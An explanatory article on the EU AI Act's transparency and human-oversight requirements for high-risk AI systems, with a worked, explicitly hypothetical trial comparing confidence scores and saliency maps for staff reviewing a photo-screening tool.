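The EU AI Act sets a standard for how people should be able to use high-risk AI systems, but does not specify what they must display to users. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and credit decisions. *Article 13*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires them to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and "use it appropriately". Providers must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any technical ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output.

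The European Commission's *Article 14* page covers human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

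Neither article requires a confidence score or a saliency map, and adding one does not show that people can use the output appropriately. Providers also owe the duties in Article 13 to deployers, not to the people affected by the decisions, so the article offers only limited support for the argument from individual rights. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Making overseers aware of the bias may not be enough, since people can know that a system makes mistakes and still accept a particular mistake.

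These rules will not apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline* on artificial intelligence. The Council gave final approval to these dates on 29 June 2026. The rules for stand-alone systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

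### Choosing a display for a photo-screening tool

Suppose an online marketplace uses a tool to screen sellers' photographs for banned goods. The tool labels each photograph "banned" or "allowed", and a staff member accepts or overrides the label. The designer can show staff a confidence score, a saliency map, both or neither. Before release, four groups of staff should judge the same photographs, each group with a different one of these four options.

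| Display | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Errors and time, compared with staff working without the tool | Staff accept most wrong labels, and another display reduces the total cost |
| Score | Calibration on the marketplace's own photographs, and whether staff check low-scoring labels more often | Scores are too high near the cut-off for checking, or staff accept more wrong labels overall |
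| Map | Acceptance of right and wrong labels separately, including with a map unrelated to the tool | Staff accept more wrong labels, or the unrelated map helps as much |
| Both | The same outcomes, compared with the score alone and the map alone | The combination is no better than the cheaper of the two, or the map makes staff ignore low scores |

Here are invented results for 1,000 photographs, of which the tool labels 900 correctly. Each wrong final decision costs the marketplace 10 minutes.

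| Display | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels overridden | Staff time (minutes) | Total cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 27 | 200 | 1,070 |
| Score | 40 | 27 | 250 | 920 |
| Map | 65 | 18 | 250 | 1,080 |
| Both | 42 | 18 | 300 | 900 |

On its own, the map reduces staff errors from 87 to 83, but staff accept more of the tool's mistakes, and viewing the map takes more time than avoiding four errors saves. Showing the map with the score saves only 20 minutes compared with showing the score alone. If each error added 5 minutes instead of 10, the score alone would take less time, at 585 minutes against 600. The designer should therefore start with the score and add the map only if a larger trial confirms the benefit.

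A trial must be much larger to detect the map's effect than the score's, because the map's effect is smaller. Each group needs to judge about 95 wrong labels for an 80% chance of detecting the score's effect, a fall in acceptance of those labels from 60% to 40%. Detecting the map's effect, an increase from 60% to 65%, takes almost 1,500 per group. These figures assume independent judgments, so a trial in which each person judges many photographs needs more judgments.

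At the tool's normal error rate, each group would need about 15,000 photographs to include 1,500 wrong labels. The designer can instead use a higher proportion of errors and then adjust the results to the normal rate, as Nguyen and colleagues did for their image classifier. But staff who see frequent errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the chosen display also needs a trial at the normal rate.

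A saliency map that doesn't help the staff could still help the engineers who audit the tool. To test this, the marketplace could train one version that relies on a seller's watermark and one that doesn't, then ask engineers to tell them apart with and without maps. If engineers with maps reject the sound version as often as the flawed one, the maps are not much use for auditing either.
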